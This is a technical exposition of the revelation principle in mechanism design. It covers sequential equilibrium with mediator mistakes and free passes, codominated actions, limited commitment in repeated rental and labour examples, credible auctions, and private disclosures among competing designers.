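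- **Consistency.** Some sequence of strategy profiles converges to the equilibrium, every profile in the sequence gives every available action a positive probability, and the beliefs are the limits of those that Bayes' rule yields along the sequence.

The small probabilities in the second condition represent mistakes, or *trembles*, and determine what a player believes when play leaves the equilibrium path. Suppose Bob learns that Ann has made one of two mistakes. If she makes the first with probability $1/k$ and the second with probability $1/k^2$, he considers the first $k$ times as likely as the second, and as $k$ grows he becomes certain of it. The definition does not specify which mistakes should be rarer, so the analyst may choose any rates that support the equilibrium. However, mistakes at different information sets must be independent, and a player must make them at the same rate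 at all histories that she cannot tell apart.

Sugaya and Wolitzky let the mediator, as well as the players, make mistakes. A player who receives a surprising message can then attribute it to another player or to the mediator. They show that, even so, a designer who requires honest and obedient play can fail to implement some outcomes that are otherwise achievable in sequential equilibrium.

### An example in three periods

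Sugaya and Wolitzky's example has two players, whom we can again call Ann and Bob, and a mediator who can also act.

1. Ann chooses an action $a_1$ from $A$, $B$ and $C$.
2. Ann privately observes a signal $\theta$, which is $n$ or $p$ with equal probability. The mediator then chooses an action $a_0$ from $A$ and $B$.
3. Bob and the mediator learn whether the two actions differed. The signal $s$ is 1 if $a_0 \ne a_1$ and 0 otherwise. Bob then chooses $a_2$, which is $P$ (punish) or $N$ (not punish).

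Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The payoffs are

$$u_{\text{Ann}} = \mathbf{1}[a_0 \ne a_1] - \mathbf{1}[a_2 = P] - 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[a_1 = C],$$

$$u_{\text{Bob}} = -\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_2 = P \text{ and } (a_1, \theta) \ne (C, p)\big].$$

Ann gains 1 if her action differs from the mediator's and loses 1 if Bob punishes her. She never has a reason to play $C$, which gives her at most −2, while $A$ and $B$ give her at least −1. Bob loses 1 by punishing, unless Ann has played $C$ and seen $p$. In that case he is indifferent, so he is willing to punish only if he is certain it has occurred.

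The designer wants the outcomes $(A, A, N)$ and $(B, B, N)$ with probability ½ each, so Ann and the mediator should always take the same action, and Bob should not punish.

This is easy to achieve in Nash equilibrium. The mediator tosses a coin to choose $A$ or $B$, recommends that action to Ann, and takes it too. The mediator then recommends $N$ to Bob if $s = 0$ and $P$ if $s = 1$. Ann gets 0 by obeying. If she switches between $A$ and $B$, she gains 1 from the mismatch and loses 1 from the punishment, so she still gets 0. Playing $C$ would give her −3. Bob never has to punish anyone in equilibrium, so being willing to punish does not lower his payoff. Under sequential equilibrium, he must also be certain, when he sees $s = 1$ and is told to play $P$, that Ann has played $C$ and seen $p$.

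### Why honest reports cannot support the punishment

Under direct communication, this belief is impossible if players are honest and obedient. The mediator can never recommend $C$ to Ann, even by mistake, because obedience would require her to play a dominated action. So if she plays $C$, she does it by mistake after a recommendation of $A$ or $B$.

Suppose this has happened. Since the mediator cannot play $C$, the signal $s$ will be 1. Ann now has to report her action and $\theta$. She has disobeyed but not lied, so the equilibrium still requires her to be honest. But her payoff does not depend on $\theta$, so she will report whatever makes punishment least likely. If punishment were less likely after the report $(C, n)$ than after $(C, p)$, she would report $n$ even if she had seen $p$. She is honest both when she has seen $n$ and when she has seen $p$ only if the two reports lead to punishment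 with the same probability.

Bob then learns nothing about $\theta$ from a recommendation to punish. He thinks that $n$ is at least as likely as $p$, and he may also suspect that Ann did not play $C$. He therefore assigns probability at most ½ to $(C, p)$. Punishing would lower his expected payoff by at least ½, so he refuses.

It would not solve the problem if the mediator normally spared Ann after she reports $C$ and recommended punishment only by a very rare mistake, more frequent after $(C, p)$ than after $(C, n)$. In the limit, Ann would be indifferent between the two reports, and Bob could still infer that she had seen $p$. But Ann could then toss a coin to choose between $A$ and $B$, and report that she had played $C$. Her action would differ from the mediator's half the time, and Bob would not punish her, so her expected payoff would be ½ instead of 0.

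### A free pass

Sugaya and Wolitzky fix the scheme by adding one message, a *free pass*. The mediator can send it to Ann in the first period instead of a recommendation. Ann learns from it that Bob will almost certainly not punish her, whatever she does or reports. The mediator never sends it in equilibrium, but might send it by mistake.

For each number $k$, the mistakes have the following probabilities:

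- The mediator sends Ann the free pass with probability $1/k$, and otherwise recommends $A$ or $B$ as before.
- After a free pass, Ann plays $A$ or $B$ with equal probability, except that she plays $C$ with probability $1/k$.
- After a free pass, the mediator recommends $N$ to Bob, except that if Ann reports $(C, p)$, the mediator recommends $P$ with probability $1/k$.
- After an ordinary recommendation, Ann plays each of the two wrong actions with probability $1/k^4$.

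Ann is willing to report honestly throughout. If she has disobeyed an ordinary recommendation, Bob will punish her whatever she reports. If she has a free pass, the chance that her report leads to punishment goes to zero as $k$ grows.

Now suppose Bob sees $s = 1$ and hears "$P$". One explanation is that Ann had a free pass, played $C$, saw $p$ and said so, and that the mediator then recommended punishment after all. This has probability

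$$\frac1k \cdot \frac1k \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac1k = \frac{1}{2k^3}.$$

The other explanation is that she disobeyed an ordinary recommendation, which has probability at most $2/k^4$. Bob therefore believes that $(a_1, \theta) = (C, p)$ with probability at least

$$\frac{1/(2k^3)}{1/(2k^3) + 2/k^4} = \frac{k}{k+4}.$$

For $k = 100$ this is 96%, and in the limit it is 100%. Bob is willing to punish, Ann obeys, and the designer gets the desired outcome.

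Bob's belief is rather contrived. The natural explanation for $s = 1$ is that Ann ignored a recommendation, but when Bob sees it he becomes certain that the mediator made two mistakes and Ann made one. Sequential equilibrium permits this because it does not restrict the relative rates of mistakes, so a designer who doubts that people reason this way should not rely on the punishment.

In this example, the designer could also use the recommendation "$C$" as the free pass, because nobody would ever obey it. This would keep the messages of direct communication but give up obedience. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that the mediator must at some point recommend $C$ and intend it to be obeyed, and the designer then needs an additional message.

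### Codominated actions

The free pass made Bob willing to punish because some belief justifies punishing. In the first example, no belief justifies $a$ for an informed Ann, so no message could have made her play it. Myerson made this distinction precise in 1986 with the concept of a *codominated* action.

An action is codominated if it is worse than some alternative whatever the player believes. It is also codominated if it would be worthwhile only if someone else took a codominated action now or later. Suppose that on leaving the office, Ann can blow out a candle or leave it burning, and that leaving it burning is worse for her whatever Bob does. Bob can call the fire brigade or do nothing, and calling is worthwhile only if the candle is burning. If they decide at the same moment, calling is codominated because it is worthwhile only if Ann leaves the candle burning, which is itself codominated.

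If Bob decides an hour later, calling is no longer codominated, even if he has not seen the candle. He can believe that Ann has already left it burning by mistake, although he cannot expect her to make a mistake in the future. A mediator could give him a reason to believe this by recommending the call only when Ann has reported that she forgot the candle.

Formally, let $B$ be a collection of actions, which may contain different actions for different players, periods and private histories. Take any period and any joint probability distribution over the mediator's plans and the past histories of signals and actions. Suppose the mediator recommends an action from $B$ with positive probability in this period and never does so later. The collection is codominated if, in every such case, at least one player who is recommended an action from $B$ would gain by departing from honest and obedient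 play. An action is codominated if it belongs to at least one codominated collection.

In the three-period example, $C$ is codominated for Ann because it is dominated. Punishing is codominated for Bob after $s = 0$, when he knows that Ann did not play $C$. Punishing is not codominated after $s = 1$, because Ann may have played $C$ and seen $p$.

### What the designer can achieve

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem covers all multistage games with finitely many periods, signals and actions. In these games, an outcome arises in a sequential equilibrium under some system of reports and messages if and only if it arises in a Nash equilibrium with direct communication in which players are honest and obedient and never take codominated actions, on or off path.

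The designer can therefore calculate what is achievable without thinking about free passes:

1. For each player and each private history, find the codominated actions.
2. Delete them from the game tree.
3. Find the outcomes of honest and obedient Nash equilibria in the tree that remains.

The third step only requires solving a finite set of linear inequalities. Myerson proved that if any deviation is profitable, some deviation that avoids codominated actions is too. Deleting those actions therefore does not make honesty too easy.

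In the three-period example, the designer deletes $C$ and also deletes punishment after $s = 0$. The Nash equilibrium described earlier uses neither, so its outcome is achievable. In the example where Ann is informed, the designer deletes $a$ for her, which removes the threat against Bob.

One direction of the theorem is fairly direct. If a player is willing to take an action in sequential equilibrium, some belief justifies it, so it is not codominated. For the other direction, Sugaya and Wolitzky generalise the free pass. They start from a *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* of the game without a mediator, which is the limit of equilibria in which everyone has to take every action with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. A player who gets a free pass now learns that this equilibrium is under way and that her reports almost certainly do not matter. The mediator sends the pass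 with probability $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and a player who gets it makes a mistake with probability $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The other players do not know whether she has a free pass, so to them she seems to make mistakes with probability $\varepsilon$, just as in the equilibrium without a mediator.

Because players with a free pass report their mistakes honestly, the mediator can occasionally respond to these reports with recommendations. Sugaya and Wolitzky choose the probabilities so that a player who is recommended a non-codominated action forms a belief that justifies taking it. They then mix this scheme with the Nash equilibrium the designer wants, and let the probability of the scheme go to zero. Players believe they are in the Nash equilibrium until they observe something impossible under it, after which they believe they are in the scheme.

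A player may be surprised more than once, and the belief that justified her first unexpected recommendation may be incompatible with the second. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore add even rarer mistakes, in which the mediator recommends an action for no particular reason. After the second surprise, the player concludes that the first recommendation was one of these mistakes. She may regret following it, but she is willing to follow the new one.

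In every case, one additional message per player and period is enough, and the mediator sends it with probability zero in equilibrium. The revelation principle therefore fails because of what the mediator must be able to say off path. The additional messages produce no outcomes beyond those of honest and obedient Nash equilibria without codominated actions.

### Mistakes that go together

Myerson had obtained the same set of outcomes with a different solution concept, *sequential communication equilibrium*, which applies only to direct communication. The mediator may make only certain recommendations, and after each of them, honesty and obedience must be optimal for every player who has not lied. Such a player believes that nobody else has lied. Myerson proved that an outcome arises in a sequential communication equilibrium exactly when an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium without codominated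 actions yields it.

Beliefs in this concept come from a *conditional probability system*, which assigns probabilities conditional on every possible event, including events of probability zero. These probabilities must fit together. If event $X$ is part of $Y$, and $Y$ is part of $Z$, then

$$\mu(X \mid Z) = \mu(X \mid Y)\,\mu(Y \mid Z).$$

Myerson showed that every such system is a limit of ordinary conditional probabilities under vanishing mistakes. But these mistakes need not be independent, and a player may even make different mistakes at two histories she cannot tell apart. A mistake by the mediator can therefore be correlated with a mistake by Ann that the mediator does not know about. The mediator does not need her to admit anything, so the designer does not need a free pass. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem shows that with one additional message, independent mistakes can achieve everything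 these correlated mistakes can.

They also extend Myerson's idea to arbitrary systems of communication. In a *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, all players derive their beliefs from one conditional probability system, and each player's strategy is optimal at every information set given those beliefs. We can imagine that the mediator secretly chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response to every possible sequence of reports, and that players revise their beliefs about the plan as the game unfolds.

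For this solution concept the revelation principle holds in full, and the mediator may recommend any action that is not codominated. Sugaya and Wolitzky first show that players never take codominated actions in the original equilibrium. By Myerson's theorem, the outcome of that equilibrium then arises in a sequential communication equilibrium, and they show how to specify the behaviour after lies that the latter leaves open. The proof for Nash equilibrium instead translates the original equilibrium directly into an honest and obedient one.

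The result requires that the mediator can make mistakes in choosing the whole plan. In a 2019 version of the paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the principle would fail here too if the mediator's mistakes were independent at each decision.

Conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium yield the same outcomes, so any solution concept between them in strictness does too. These include several refinements, some of which do not allow a player's action to reveal information she does not have. An applied economist can therefore calculate achievable outcomes without choosing among them.

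### Games in which honesty and obedience are enough

In several important classes of games, the revelation principle also holds for sequential equilibrium.

Suppose that no player can be certain that someone else has deviated, because everything she might observe after another player's deviation could also happen in equilibrium. Then each of her information sets is either on path, where Nash equilibrium already requires her to act optimally, or one that she reaches only by deviating herself. The designer can make her behaviour after her own deviations optimal without affecting the other players' incentives. Every Nash equilibrium outcome is therefore also the outcome of an honest and obedient sequential equilibrium.

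The three-period example does not meet this condition, because Bob knows that something has gone wrong when he sees $s = 1$. If the signal were sometimes 1 by accident, he would have to punish Ann on path. He would refuse, so the scheme would not even be a Nash equilibrium.

With only one agent, nobody else can deviate, so the same argument applies. This case covers many models in which an employer motivates a single worker over time or decides what information to give her.

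In social learning settings, each agent acts in only one period, and her payoff depends only on her own action and an unknown state of the world. For example, a navigation service might persuade some commuters to try a new route so that it can advise later ones. If a commuter's planned response to an unexpected message is unreasonable, the designer can change it without giving anyone else a new reason to disobey, because nobody else's payoff depends on it. This argument would not work if commuters chose routes repeatedly and caused congestion for each other.

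In pure adverse selection, agents only report and the mediator takes all the actions, so no agent needs a reason to punish. Agents also have no mistaken actions to report, so the general construction works without a free pass. Nash equilibrium and sequential equilibrium again yield the same outcomes.

In games of **pure moral hazard**, the only problem is that the mediator cannot control the agents' actions. Each agent's total payoff is the sum of her payoffs in each period, which depend only on that period's actions. The probabilities of signals depend only on the most recent actions. Whether a belief can justify an action therefore never depends on what has happened before, so the mediator does not need to ask about the past. This class includes finitely repeated games without private information about payoffs.

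The revelation principle holds for pure moral hazard, but Nash equilibrium can yield more outcomes than sequential equilibrium. For example, players might cooperate in the first period only because someone threatens to take a dominated action in the last period, and sequential equilibrium rules out such threats.

The problem therefore mainly affects games in which several agents each learn and act over time. In the three-period example, Ann has a hidden action and a private signal, and Bob will punish her only if he knows about both.

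### A mediator who makes no mistakes

Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that their theorem depends on the mediator's mistakes. If the mediator is a computer program, for instance, players may be sure that it works as intended, and they must then blame every surprising message on each other.

Gerardi and Myerson study this case in games where players report once, receive one message each, and then act simultaneously. With at least three players, the designer loses nothing. Each player reports her type and a number, which is 1 in equilibrium. The mediator uses the second-highest number to select from a list of plans, the first of which is the one the designer wants. No player can change the plan on her own, but a player who receives an unexpected recommendation can believe that two others have reported higher numbers by mistake. The designer can choose the rates of these mistakes to produce the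 beliefs that the mediator's mistakes would have produced.

With two players, this method fails, and the designer can lose outcomes. In one of Gerardi and Myerson's examples, Ann will obey an unexpected recommendation only if she is certain that Bob has a particular type and is about to play $e$. If Bob has this type, he will play $e$ only if he is certain that Ann is not following that recommendation. If the mediator makes the recommendation by mistake, Bob does not know about it and plays $e$. If the recommendation results from a false report by Bob, he knows what he reported and must allow that Ann may have received the recommendation. He then does not play $e$, so she has no reason to obey.

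Direct communication can also be too restrictive if the mediator makes no mistakes. In another example, Ann might receive either of two unexpected recommendations, both following the same false report by Bob. She is willing to obey the first only if she believes Bob has a certain type with probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and the second only if that probability is between 1/9 and 1/3. Since both recommendations are equally likely after his report, they lead her to the same belief, so she cannot be willing to obey both. If Bob has two additional reports that he might send by mistake, her belief can be 3/4 after one recommendation and 1/4 after the other. Here the designer has to add reports from a player, rather than a message from the mediator like the free pass.

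Sugaya and Wolitzky report that, in multistage games, the results for undetectable deviations, one agent and social learning still hold when the mediator makes no mistakes. Under pure adverse selection, the designer can still get arbitrarily close to every outcome.

Players can sometimes replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) considers equilibria that are also safe against joint deviations by up to $m$ players. If all messages arrive on schedule, more than $3m$ players are enough to replace the mediator. If messages can be delayed arbitrarily, there must be more than $4m$. Four players are therefore enough when messages arrive on schedule and only single players deviate, whereas an earlier result required five.

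### Continuous types and infinite horizons

The theorem does not cover models with a continuum of types, which economists often use in applied work so that they can work out incentive constraints with calculus. Sequential equilibrium in its original form does not apply to a continuum of actions or reports, because uncountably many actions cannot each have positive probability. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that their revelation principle for conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends to infinite games under suitable technical conditions. Their proof does not carry over directly, because it uses Myerson's result that conditional probability systems are limits of vanishing mistakes, which holds only in finite games.

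*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) shows what can go wrong and defines sequential equilibrium for games that avoid the problem. In one example, Ann chooses a number between 0 and 1 while Bob chooses 0 or 1. She then sees the product of the two numbers and guesses Bob's choice. She pays the number she chose, plus 1 if she guesses wrong, and Bob wants her to guess wrong. Any positive number reveals Bob's choice and zero reveals nothing, but she pays less for smaller numbers. She therefore has no best choice, and the game does not even have a Nash equilibrium.

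Greinecker and colleagues exclude such jumps in information by requiring that players observe continuous actions only with noise, so that a small change in an action causes only a small change in the probabilities of what others see. Sequential equilibria then exist, even in games with infinitely many periods. In finite games, the new definition selects the same strategies as the old one. But the noise requirement excludes a mediator who is a player in the game and hears exact reports of a continuous type, which is the standard arrangement in a direct mechanism. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) instead replaces the sequences of mistakes with a simpler, local condition on beliefs, which also applies to games with a continuum of actions.

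Sugaya and Wolitzky also assume a last period. For an infinite horizon, *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) proves a revelation principle for a single agent who cares about her long-run average payoff. The designer can restrict attention to direct mechanisms in which the agent's best response is to participate in every period and report her type truthfully. With one agent, however, there is no second player whose willingness to punish depends on the first player's confession.

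Some game trees have no common periods, because what one player does determines whether and when another moves. A player may then learn something about what has happened just from the arrival of a message. Economists have proposed several ways to model communication in such games, and Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open which outcomes a mediator can achieve in them.

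## Designers who cannot commit and designers who compete

The simulation proof assumes that the designer keeps her promise about how she will use people's reports. A seller who will deal with the same customer again next month may be unable to make such a promise.

### Renting to the same buyer twice

Suppose a seller rents out a machine for two periods. The buyer's value per period is either 1 or 3 and is the same in both periods. The seller has no costs, and neither side discounts the future. She can commit to the terms of the current rental, but she sets the second price only after hearing the buyer's first report.

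Suppose that in period 1 she rents to both types, at a price of $L$ if the buyer reports 1 and $H$ if he reports 3. If he is honest, she then knows his value and charges exactly that in period 2, so he gains nothing more. A buyer with value 3 therefore gains $3 - H$ from honesty. If he reports 1 instead, he pays $L$ now and gets the machine for 1 later, which gives him

$$(3 - L) + (3 - 1) = 5 - L.$$

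A buyer with value 3 is honest only if $H \le L - 2$, so the seller has to give him a discount of at least 2 for admitting his high value. But a buyer with value 1 would then also claim to have value 3, take the discount, and refuse to rent at a price of 3 in period 2. He is honest only if $L \le H$, and no prices satisfy both conditions.

A seller who could commit to future prices could easily get the buyer to report his value honestly. Suppose that value is 3 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. The seller would do best to promise a price of 3 in both periods, which earns her 4 on average. If she could not commit, she would cut the price to 1 after an honest report of 1, so a buyer with value 3 would wait for the cut.

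She can still get honest reports if she refuses to rent to low-value buyers in period 1. A buyer with value 3 could gain 2 by waiting, so she can charge him at most 1 in period 1. She then earns 1 + 3 from a high-value buyer and 1 from a low-value buyer, or 3 on average. She would earn as much by renting to everyone at 1 in period 1, without asking for reports, and charging 3 in period 2.

### A buyer who sometimes lies

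The seller earns more if a high-value buyer sometimes lies. Suppose she charges 3 in period 1, and a buyer with value 3 claims to have value 1, and so goes without the machine, with probability 1/4. The buyers who claim a value of 1 are then all the low-value buyers (1/3 of the population) and a quarter of the high-value buyers (another 1/6). One in three of them has value 3, so in period 2 the seller expects to earn 1 from each of them whether she charges 1 or 3, and she is willing to keep the price at 3. High-value buyers gain nothing from either report, so they are willing to randomise. The seller earns 1.5 in period 1 and 2 in period 2, or 3.5 in total.

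Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that a principal who cannot fully commit and faces a single agent can always rely on type reports. Honesty is an optimal strategy for the agent, but he may lie with positive probability. The result covers *incentive-efficient* equilibria. An equilibrium is incentive-efficient if no other equilibrium gives the principal more and each type of the agent the same payoff. For any such equilibrium, under any system of messages, some equilibrium with type reports gives each type the same payoff and the principal at least as much.

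Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, set out the main step of the proof. Suppose there are $n$ types and the agent uses more than $n$ messages. Each message leaves the principal with a belief about the type, and these beliefs average out to the prior. By a standard result in geometry, some $n$ or fewer of them also average out to the prior under different weights. We can therefore drop the other messages and rescale how often each type sends the remaining ones. Each remaining message still leads to the same belief, and so to the same action. The agent's payoff does not change, because each type was indifferent among the messages it sent. Efficiency ensures that the principal does not lose either. Finally, we name the messages after the types so that every type sends its own name with positive probability.

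This argument can fail with several agents. Bester and Strausz found a counterexample in which only one of two agents has private information. Evans and Reiche show that payments made at the outset solve the problem when only one agent has private information, but not when both do. In their example, the principal must be unsure of the first agent's type to be willing to take the actions that induce the second agent to reveal hers. The first agent has two types but needs three messages. With probability ½ he reveals his type, and otherwise he sends an uninformative third message. This gives an expected total payoff of 13/8, which no equilibrium with only two messages per agent reaches.

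### A mechanism that releases a belief

The seller can also leave the randomising to a device whose output both sides can see. The buyer privately enters his value. If he enters 1, the device always displays "unclear". If he enters 3, it displays "high" with probability 3/4 and "unclear" with probability 1/4. He rents the machine at a price of 3 after "high" and goes without it after "unclear". The outcome is the same as before, but now the buyer always enters his true value.

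The display affects the seller's later behaviour only through her belief about the buyer, so the device could display that belief instead. After "high", she is certain that his value is 3, and after "unclear", she believes that his value is 3 with probability 1/3. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, call a mechanism *canonical* if the agent reports a type, the mechanism publicly releases a belief about the type, and the allocation depends on the report only through this belief.

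Their theorem covers games in which a designer chooses a new mechanism every period and deals with one agent whose type never changes. Any outcome of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in such a game, whatever reports and messages the mechanisms use, also arises in an equilibrium with canonical mechanisms. In that equilibrium, every type that the designer considers possible participates and reports truthfully. The mechanism releases a belief about the agent's type, and this matches the belief that the designer forms by Bayes' rule after seeing it.

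Part of the proof shows that the agent need not report the messages he sent to earlier mechanisms. If two agents of the same type behave differently only because they sent different messages in the past, they must be indifferent between the two behaviors. One can therefore replace both with a single strategy that leaves the outcome unchanged.

The messages in the original game may also have helped to randomise allocations or coordinate future play. Doval and Skreta let the canonical mechanism randomise allocations itself and add a public lottery to coordinate play. They use beliefs instead of having the mechanism recommend tomorrow's mechanism, the way a mediator recommends actions, because tomorrow's mechanism would itself contain recommendations of further mechanisms, and so on.

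With this theorem we can check that the seller in the rental example cannot earn more than 3.5. Let $q_3$ and $q_1$ be the probabilities that buyers with values 3 and 1 rent in period 1, and let $c$ be the probability that a buyer with value 1 is offered a price of 1 in period 2. A high-value buyer can imitate a low-value one, and gains 2 whenever this gets him the machine at a price that a low-value buyer would pay. The seller therefore has to leave him at least $2(q_1 + c)$. He always rents in period 2, so her revenue is at most

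$$\tfrac23\big[3q_3 + 3 - 2(q_1 + c)\big] + \tfrac13(q_1 + c) \;=\; 2 + 2q_3 - (q_1 + c).$$

With commitment she could set $q_3 = 1$ and $q_1 = c = 0$, for a revenue of 4. Without it, she charges 3 in period 2 only if she believes that the buyer's value is 3 with probability at least 1/3. At least a share $1 - q_1 - c$ of low-value buyers neither rent in period 1 nor get the low price later. For every two of them, at least one high-value buyer must lead the mechanism to release the same beliefs and also go without the machine. Since there are twice as many high-value buyers as low-value ones,

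$$q_3 \ \le\ 1 - \tfrac14(1 - q_1 - c).$$

Her revenue is therefore at most $3.5 - \tfrac12(q_1 + c)$, and the device above attains the maximum of 3.5.

### When a noisy device is better than a lying agent

In the rental example, the seller earns no more with the device than with a buyer who lies. In other cases the device earns more, because an agent will randomise only if he is indifferent between his reports, while a device can randomise regardless of his preferences.

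*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) gives the example of an employer who can commit to a wage for each message but chooses the speed of work afterwards. A worker is equally likely to be weak or strong. At speed $y$, a weak worker produces $10y - y^2$ and bears a cost of $y^2/5$, while a strong one produces $10y - y^2/4$ and bears a cost of $y^2/6$.

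The employer can get honest reports, and she then sets a speed of 5 for weak workers and 20 for strong ones. The lowest wages that keep both types honest are 5 and 67.5, which leave her an expected profit of 26.25. She does better with wages of 5 and 20 if weak workers claim to be strong half the time. She is then less sure that a worker who claims to be strong really is, so she sets a speed of only 10. The lower speed reduces the wage she has to pay, and her profit rises to 27.5.

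With the best noisy device, workers report honestly, but the device classifies about 20% of weak workers as strong. Profit rises to about 28.7. A weak worker gains about 1 if the device classifies him correctly and loses about 4 if it does not. He would never choose the message that classifies him as strong, but he accepts the gamble because he breaks even on average.

Doval and Skreta find a similar advantage for a seller who has two periods to sell one durable good. Earlier work had shown that posted prices are best if the seller sees the buyer's message. Under certain conditions on the distribution of values, a sufficiently patient seller can do better with canonical mechanisms by rationing. Buyers with high values get the good for certain in period 1, and those with intermediate values get it with some probability at another price. If the good remains unsold, the seller cannot tell whether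 the buyer has a low value or was unlucky, so she has less reason to cut the price. This advantage may not carry over to longer horizons, because a seller with more mechanisms to choose from also has more ways to depart from her plan later.

All of these schemes require a device that hides the buyer's report from the seller. If she runs the device and can read what he enters, he has the same reason to lie as before.

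### An auctioneer whom bidders cannot check

The seller in the rental example at least keeps to the current rules. An auctioneer who takes bids in private may be able to break them unnoticed, for example by inventing a second-highest bid. Li's result about such auctioneers concerned the bidders' incentives, whereas Akbarpour and Li (2018) study the auctioneer's incentives in *Credible Mechanisms*.

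In their model, the auctioneer contacts bidders privately, one at a time. Each bidder sees only her own conversation with the auctioneer, whether she wins, and what she pays. A deviation from the promised rules is *safe* if whatever each bidder sees always has an innocent explanation, meaning that she could have seen the same thing under the promised rules for some types of the other bidders. A mechanism is *credible* if no safe deviation increases the auctioneer's expected payoff.

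Some safe deviations change what the auctioneer says during the mechanism. For example, a middleman who earns a 10% commission for passing a seller's price on to a buyer can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference, and neither of them will notice. Having everyone announce their bids publicly at the same moment would solve the problem, but bidders often want privacy, and auctioneers use it to make collusion harder.

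Akbarpour and Li's main results are about auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays. Bidders have independent private values drawn from the same distribution $F$, with density $f$. This distribution is *regular*, which means that $v - (1 - F(v))/f(v)$ increases with the value $v$. In this setting:

- The first-price auction with a reserve price is the only credible *static* mechanism, where static means that each bidder moves once and knows nothing about the others' moves. This result holds in the limit, as the gaps between possible values shrink to zero.
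- The ascending auction with an optimal reserve price is the only credible strategy-proof mechanism.

To see why the first-price auction is credible, suppose that in some static auction a bidder could win with the same bid at two different prices, depending on her rivals. The auctioneer could always charge her the higher one. In a credible static auction, each bid that can win must therefore have a single price, and the auctioneer then wants to sell to whoever has to pay the most. (With widely spaced values, the auction can also offer one bidder a posted price at which she is sure to win.)

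The direct version of the first-price auction from the first section, in which a winner who reports $r$ pays $r/2$, is credible for the same reason. But for honesty to be a dominant strategy in a revenue-maximising auction, the winner's payment has to depend on the other bids, and an auctioneer who has collected all the reports can exaggerate those bids. So no direct mechanism in this setting is both credible and strategy-proof. A designer who wants both needs a tree that limits what the auctioneer knows when she speaks to each bidder.

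In the ascending auction, the auctioneer can still invent a rival, but the real bidder may quit. Suppose values are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the reserve price is ½, which is optimal. Bob has declined to bid, and Ann has accepted ½. If the auctioneer pretends that Bob is still bidding and asks Ann for 0.6, Ann accepts with probability 0.8. The expected revenue is 0.48, less than the 0.5 available for certain. Pretending is unprofitable here because of the reserve price. If bidding instead starts at zero and Bob quits at 0.2, the auctioneer can pretend that he is still in until the price reaches ½. Ann stays in with probability 0.625, so the expected revenue is about 0.31 instead of 0.2.

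If losers may also have to pay, other static auctions become credible, including some in which everyone pays their bid. If bidders' values come from different distributions, the credible strategy-proof auction is an ascending auction in which the price can rise faster for some bidders than for others.

### What agents know about rival designers

A designer who keeps every promise may still need more than type reports if she has competitors. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann wants two units of a good and values each at 10, so she has only one possible type. One seller offers a single unit for 5 or two units for 11, and a second seller offers a single unit for 5. Ann buys one unit from each. If the second seller raised her price above 6, Ann would buy both units from the first. The offer of two units therefore limits the second seller's price, although Ann never takes it. If the first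 seller only asked for Ann's type, he would always get the same answer and could offer only one deal. If that deal were the single unit for 5, the second seller could charge up to 10.

The first seller can learn something about his rival's offer from Ann's choice from the menu. In general, agents may need to describe the rival's whole mechanism, which may in turn depend on their reports about the first seller's mechanism. Attar and colleagues review how economists have dealt with this regress. Epstein and Peters (1999) constructed a set of universal mechanisms in which agents can report both their types and what they know about the market, and proved a revelation principle for them. Martimort and Stole (2002), among others, showed that if there is only one agent, each designer can simply offer a menu and let the agent choose.

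In these universal mechanisms, every agent knows how each designer's decision depends on the messages she receives. Attar and colleagues instead let designers give agents different information about this rule, for example by telling only some bidders the reserve price. They show that such *private disclosures* can protect a designer from her competitors.

In their example, the state is "left" or "right" with equal probability. Ann and Bob know the state, but Carol does not. Two designers, whom we can call Dan and Ella, each name a state. Dan's payoff is the negative of Ella's, and the three agents all get the same payoff:

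| | Dan names the true state | Dan names the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| **Ella names the true state** | Ella 5, agents 8 | Ella 6, agents 4.5 |
| **Ella names the wrong state** | Ella 5, agents 1 | Ella 6, agents 4.5 |

Without private disclosures, Dan can hold Ella to 5. If she always names "left", the agents want Dan to be wrong when the state is "right". But he can ask both Ann and Bob what the state is, and name "right" whenever their answers differ. Then neither agent can mislead him alone when the state is "right", and neither wants to mislead him when it is "left". Dan may need a different rule if Ella does something else, so he lets the three agents recommend one and follows any rule that at least two of them recommend. Yamashita (2010) introduced mechanisms of this kind.

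Now suppose Ella chooses at random, naming "left" with probability 2/3, and tells only Ann which state she has drawn. When Ella's choice is wrong, Ann gets 4.5 if Dan is wrong too and only 1 if he is right, so she wants the same thing as Ella. To hold Ella to 5, Dan would have to ignore Ann. Carol doesn't know the state, so he would have to rely on Bob. But when the state is "right", Bob expects

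$$\tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 8 = \tfrac{10}{3}$$

if Dan names it correctly, and 4.5 if he does not. Bob therefore claims that the state is "left", and Ella gets more than 5. Attar and colleagues show that with private disclosures she gets at least $5\tfrac16$ in every equilibrium. Telling Bob as well would defeat the purpose, because he and Ann could then check each other again.

Private disclosures can also help designers coordinate. Suppose one designer has secretly chosen 0 or 1 and wants a second designer to learn the choice, but neither Ann nor Bob should know it when they report. The first designer can give Ann a random 0 or 1, then give Bob the same digit if the choice is 0 and the other digit if it is 1. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the choice, but the second designer can work it out by comparing the digits that Ann and Bob pass on. Attar and colleagues use this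 kind of encryption to support an equilibrium outcome that even universal mechanisms cannot produce.

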